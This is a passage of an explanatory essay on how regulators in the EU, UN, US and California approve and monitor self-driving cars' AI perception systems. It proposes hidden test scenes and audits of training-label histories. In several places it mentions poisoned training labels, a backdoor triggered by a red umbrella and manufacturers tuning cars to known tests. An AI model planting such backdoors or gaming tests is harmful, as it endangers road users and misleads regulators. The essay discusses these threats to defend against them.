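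The meaning of "safety component" may be disputed. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who analysed the AI Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021, compare its definition with the one in EU machinery law. In machinery law, a safety component is something the machine can run without, such as an emergency stop. A self-driving car's detector wouldn't meet that definition, because the car can't run without it. The AI Act's definition is broader and includes any component whose failure endangers people, which would cover a detector that misses pedestrians. Fernández Llorca and colleagues still want lawmakers to specify which of a car's many AI systems count.

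*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It includes criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios and whether its simulations are sound. It also requires manufacturers to report data from cars in use.

### UN Regulation 185

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first global rules on automated driving systems, with identical requirements under two treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under a 1958 treaty, the requirements become UN Regulation 185, and countries that apply it accept each other's approvals. Under a 1998 treaty, whose members include the US, China and Canada, they become Global Technical Regulation 26, which is binding in a country only after that country turns it into national law.

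Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although news reports said that the forum had adopted the rules. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) called it a draft that will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The treaty has 62 members, so at least 13 would have to object by the end of January 2027 to block it. That seems unlikely, since the members who voted in June were unanimous.

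The manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It does this through a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and road tests, with no fixed test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. They can also demand demonstrations or more tests, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley.

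Pedestrians in night rain are clearly foreseeable, so an authority could require separate results for them. The rules also cover some rarer cases. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that one annex lists animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, so a manufacturer could hardly leave out a dog crossing the road. A backdoor triggered by a red umbrella is much harder to foresee, and an audit of scenarios would probably not find it.

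The rules are also incomplete. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has proposed looking into end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does all the driving, because investigators may not be able to find the cause of an accident.

### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

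In the EU and Japan, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a system called type approval. In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. NHTSA can then investigate defects and require a recall.

As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. The June vote doesn't change this by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating the global rules or give written notice of why it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on work zones, emergency responders and safety cases, among others, but none of the titles mentions training data.

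California also requires companies to get permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before they test driverless cars or put them into service. To put them into service, a company must certify that it is satisfied, based on its own testing, that the cars are safe. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its revised rules adds a definition of system failures that affect the driving task. However, a detector that misses a pedestrian gives no error message, so the company may not know about the failure. The DMV can also restrict permits after incidents, as it did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

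The two systems are good at finding different failures. Suppose a detector fails in a condition that comes up once every 100,000 miles. A 1,000-mile approval test has only about a 1% chance of encountering that condition. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would encounter it about four times a day, but on roads where the failure could hurt people.

An approval authority can ask for results by condition and for records of who changed the labels, which a test drive can't provide. It can refuse approval if the answers are poor, and it might learn of 161 deleted boxes before anyone was hurt. But it depends heavily on what the manufacturer gives it. Under mutual recognition, a fault that one authority overlooks can also reach every country that accepts its approval.

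American investigators start from a real failure, so they know which condition to examine. But a recall can fix what a car does without establishing why its detector failed. The notices for the 2025 and 2026 recalls didn't trace any failure to particular training data. If poisoned labels caused a failure, the manufacturer could patch one detector and train the next on the same labels.

European authorities can retest cars that are already on sale. Older rules usually set a few test conditions, and a car that passed under those conditions met the requirement. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that newer rules let authorities retest cars under a broad range of conditions. Under the UN system, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained model counts as a new version and needs fresh validation and assessment before the manufacturer installs it as an update.

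### What cars in use can report

Regulation 185 and its global counterpart require manufacturers to monitor their cars on the road and report serious safety events. The European Commission has studied which measurements could give early warning. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The estimated time to a collision scored 0.832.

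These measurements are less useful if they come from the faulty detector. A car affected by ShrinkBox would record about 5 metres more space ahead than it had, and a car that never detected a pedestrian would record no near miss with her.

Recordings can help if they include raw sensor data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that certain events make the car's data recorder save a detailed history, so that a regulator can compare what the car did with what it should have done. But if the car passes close to a woman it hasn't detected, there may be no event to trigger the recording.

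Suppliers think regulators already ask for too much data. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud costs and make vehicles more complicated. That is a reasonable objection to keeping every camera frame from every car, but a much weaker one to keeping the history of the training labels, which needs little storage. At 200 bytes per entry, a log with one entry for each of the 12 million LiDAR boxes in the first Waymo dataset would take 2.4 gigabytes.

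### Should regulators set perception tests?

Manufacturers have good reasons to resist a fixed test that every detector must pass. A test written around today's road users could soon be out of date if new kinds appear, as electric scooters did. Developers can also tune a car to a known test, such as one with standard dummies. Finally, an end-to-end system may not output any bounding boxes to grade.

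Detectors are updated frequently, and if every retrained version needed a new approval, a manufacturer might have to wait before it could fix a dangerous fault. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities examine how a manufacturer manages its AI, including its data, instead of testing each product's AI. GlobalAutoRegs says this would avoid the need to reapprove model updates. It would be faster, but a well-run company can still receive poisoned labels from a contractor, and nobody outside the company would have tested the resulting detector.

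Safety researchers argue that outsiders need more than the manufacturer's own evidence. Fernández Llorca and colleagues want proof that test scenes and dummies represent real traffic, and warn that without it, excellent test results may bring little improvement in road safety. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, likewise calls the new rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

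The manufacturers' arguments are much stronger against a fixed, published test than against a hidden set of scenes that an independent body records and regularly replaces. That body could publish how many pedestrians the test included in each condition and how many the car responded to in time. This measure would also work for an end-to-end system. Manufacturers would still have to trust the body to keep the scenes secret and label them well, and someone would have to pay for new recordings every year.

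Hidden scenes would work well for finding weaknesses in fog, smoke or night rain, but they would rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so they couldn't replace access to the training data. An authority could have that data checked without holding a copy of the whole dataset. It could require the manufacturer to keep the exact version used to train each detector, along with the label history, and let independent inspectors examine a sample they choose. This would expose some trade secrets to the inspectors, but far fewer than publishing the data would.
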